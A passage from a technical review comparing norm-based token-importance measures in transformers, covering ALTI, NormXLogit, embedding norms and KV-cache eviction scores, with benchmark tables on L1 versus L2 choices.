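In the counterexample, three tokens supply (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (1, 1), with no constant, so the output is (1, 1). Their L1 norms are 6, 6 and 2, so dividing importance in proportion to the norms would give 43 per cent to each of the two tokens that cancel each other. ALTI instead uses each token's L1 distance from the output. These distances are 6, 6 and 0, and the output's own L1 norm is 2, so ALTI assigns all the importance to the third token.

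Ferrando and colleagues chose a distance because norms ignore direction, which varies a good deal among the vectors T_j. They used the L1 norm for this distance because the Euclidean norm squares every entry and so gives outlier dimensions even more weight. They also tested the two choices separately, on three sentiment datasets and one subject–verb agreement dataset. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged here over the four datasets.

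| Measure of contribution | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| Euclidean distance to the output | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.276 |
| L1 distance to the output | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.314 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each vector with the output. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance adds less, though it helps in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is one of the few tests of L1 against L2 with everything else fixed. It favours L1, but only for distances between internal vectors.

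In the main experiments, ALTI beat every gradient method on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With BERT on IMDB film reviews, for example, its comprehensiveness was 0.308, compared with 0.214 for the Euclidean norm of integrated gradients. ALTI's scores also varied less across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

However, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, ALTI stops before the classifier, so it gives one set of scores per text and cannot explain why the model chose one class over another. If the classifier in the three-token example uses the direction (1, −1), the tokens contribute 6, −6 and 0, and the third token, which gets all of ALTI's credit, has no effect on the result. The good erasure scores suggest that such cases don't dominate in practice, at least for models trained to put the information the classifier uses into one vector.

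The same experiments used two versions of gradient times input as baselines. Ferrando and colleagues' formula for the "mean" version averages the absolute values of the products, so it ranks tokens by their absolute sum. It did slightly better than the Euclidean norm of the same products in all six comprehensiveness comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.016, so the two norms are nearly interchangeable here too. The experiments didn't include the dot product.

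### Embedding norms and rare words

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, bring in the part that ALTI leaves out. After a single forward pass, they apply the model's classification head to the final vector of every token, not only to the special token that normally feeds it. The logit for the predicted class becomes that token's score, which they call LogAt. They then multiply it by the length of the token's input embedding:

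$$\text{score}(t)=\|x(t)\|_2\times\text{LogAt}(t)$$

NormXLogit uses the Euclidean norm rather than the absolute sum, but both measures assume that larger vectors matter more. Abbasi and colleagues explain that attention mixes the tokens' vectors, so they expect those with larger norms to contribute more to the result.

They also tested the norm and the head score separately, which shows how much each contributes. The table gives comprehensiveness for two of their three models, averaged over removing different shares of the tokens. SST-2 is the film-review dataset from earlier experiments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question.

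| Model and task | Random order | Gradient times input, absolute sum | Embedding norm alone | LogAt alone | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SST-2 | 0.256 | 0.236 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Llama 2, MultiNLI | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 0.284 | 0.353 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.245 | 0.339 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 0.361 | 0.456 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 |
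| BERT, QNLI | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 |

The norm alone beats a random order for BERT, but for Llama 2 it does so only on SST-2. Multiplying the classification head's score by the norm clearly helps BERT on SST-2, makes little difference on BERT's other two tasks, and adds nothing for Llama 2. Most of NormXLogit's success therefore comes from the classification head, which is the part tied to the prediction. DecompX, a method built specifically for BERT-type models, scored higher than NormXLogit on all three BERT tasks, with 0.574, 0.585 and 0.460.

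NormXLogit does worse on sufficiency. On MultiNLI, keeping only its top tokens preserved the predictions of Llama 2 and BERT less well than keeping random ones. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the method picking tokens that matter together with their context, which the test removes.

Abbasi and colleagues used the L1 norm to aggregate all their gradient baselines, so the gradient column is a rare test of the absolute sum on a decoder language model. For Llama 2, the absolute sums of the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did worse than a random order on SST-2 but better than one on QNLI. They compared no other aggregation methods, so the poor results on SST-2 may come from the gradients themselves.

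An embedding's length partly tracks word frequency rather than influence on the prediction. Abbasi and colleagues cite Oyama and colleagues (2023), who found that this length reflects information gain, roughly how much a word's presence reveals about the words around it. Tokens with long embeddings tend to be the rarest in a text. This fits the argument for the all-zero baseline in integrated gradients, which is that training leaves unimportant words with short vectors.

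Rare words often carry the content of a sentence, which would explain why the norm alone can beat a random order. The norm did best on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. With DeBERTa, removing the tokens with the largest embedding norms cut the average correlation with the correct ratings to 0.199, compared with 0.320 for NormXLogit and 0.430 for a random order. Abbasi and colleagues point out that the sentences in a pair tend to be short and to begin alike, so the words that decide the rating are often less frequent ones near the end.

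The same tendency makes the method less reliable when a common word decides the answer, as "not" often does. The norm of a token's embedding also stays the same whatever the sentence or question. That may help norms agree across translations, but it makes them poorly suited to explaining a particular prediction.

### Value vectors and the memory of a language model

The L1 norm of a representation is better justified for a different purpose, choosing which tokens to drop from a model's memory during text generation. As a decoder generates text, each attention head stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token gets. These stored vectors, called the KV cache, grow in number with the length of the text and can fill a processor's memory, so many systems delete the entries of tokens that seem unimportant.

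Most early deletion methods looked only at the attention weights, not at the value vectors that a head combines with them. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied the attention that a token had received by the L1 norm of its value vector:

$$I(t)=S(t)\cdot\|v(t)\|_1$$

They tested this on 16 long-text tasks with two 7-billion-parameter models, keeping half the cache. They added the norm to two existing methods: H2O, which accumulates attention over the whole text, and Scissorhands, which uses a recent window. Adding the norm improved results on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the model and method.

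Guo and colleagues also compared norms, using H2O and Llama 2 on four question-answering tasks. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 28.00 for L1, 27.70 for L2 and 27.71 for the largest entry. They conclude that L1 works best, but L2 was ahead on two of the four tasks. H2O without any norm averaged 27.11, so including the size of the value vector mattered more than how it was measured.

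Guo and colleagues always keep the first 20 or 40 tokens, regardless of their score. The first tokens of a text often receive enormous attention but have value vectors close to zero, so the product ranks them low. Deleting these tokens, called attention sinks, still damages the model because attention weights must add up to 1. If a sink with a zero value vector has a weight of 0.8 and two other tokens have 0.1 each, the output is 0.1v₁ + 0.1v₂. Without the sink, the weights of the other two rise to 0.5 each, and the output becomes five times as large.

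*CriticalKV* (Feng, Lv et al., 2025) derives its use of the L1 norm from an upper bound on how far the attention output moves, in L1 distance, when the model deletes part of the cache. It first multiplies each value vector by the head's output matrix, which gives the vector that the head adds to the model's running state. It then multiplies the L1 norm of this vector by the token's attention weight, and the bound falls as the sum of these products over the kept tokens rises. This works only if the kept tokens hold more than half the attention, so *CriticalKV* reserves part of the cache for the tokens with the highest attention weights and uses the product to fill the rest.

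Adding Feng and colleagues' rule to three existing methods cut the loss in quality by more than half on average across 29 datasets. The rule also reduced how much the output changed in over 92 per cent of the heads in the Llama model. They chose L1 for simplicity and report similar gains with L2.

Later methods differ in what they measure. *DepthKV* (2026) still multiplies attention by the L1 norm by default. *AhaKV* (2025) squares the Euclidean norm and averages it over neighbouring tokens, because the raw norms vary too much from one token to the next. *DistillCache* (2026) uses the Euclidean norm as one of five inputs to a learned rule.

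For keys, smaller vectors matter more, so a rule that always equated size with importance would rank them in the wrong order. *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) reports that the norm of a token's key correlates with its attention, and *PagedEviction* (2025) describes the relationship as inverse. *PagedEviction* therefore divides the norm of the value by the norm of the key, which avoids tracking attention.

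Even for value vectors, zero may be the wrong point to measure from. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) scores a token by the Euclidean distance between its value vector and the average of all value vectors in the cache. Future attention is unknown, but if we assume it will be uniform, the head's output is that average, and deleting a token moves the output in proportion to this distance. Suppose nine tokens have the value vector (10, 10) and one has (0, 0). Deleting the zero vector moves the output nine times as far as deleting any of the others, even though its norm is the smallest.

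Park and colleagues compared the distance with the norm alone on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, keeping about 2,000 of 8,000 tokens. None of the scores in the table uses attention. The figures are percentages of each model's performance with a full cache.

| Model | Large value norm | Distance from the average value | Small key norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.1 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 54.2 | 99.4 | 59.5 |
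| Gemma3-4B | 59.4 | 87.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.2 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 95.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.7 | 97.6 | 59.7 |

The value norm is nearly as good as the distance for the two Qwen models and far worse for the other four. The small-key rule performs best on Llama and fails almost completely on Gemma3. Whether size predicts usefulness evidently depends on the model's design, even when usefulness only means that the model still performs well afterwards. Park and colleagues used Euclidean norms, but the absolute sum also measures size from zero and ignores direction.

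These methods succeed if the model still writes good answers with less memory, which is a different standard from explaining a prediction. A cache score has to cover questions that nobody has asked yet, so the worst case over possible later uses of a token is a suitable basis for it, and keeping a useless token takes up only a little memory. A token may also have been decisive for an answer even if its cache entry can be safely deleted. By the time the system deletes the entry, attention has often already copied the token's content into the representations of later tokens, and the answer can depend on those.
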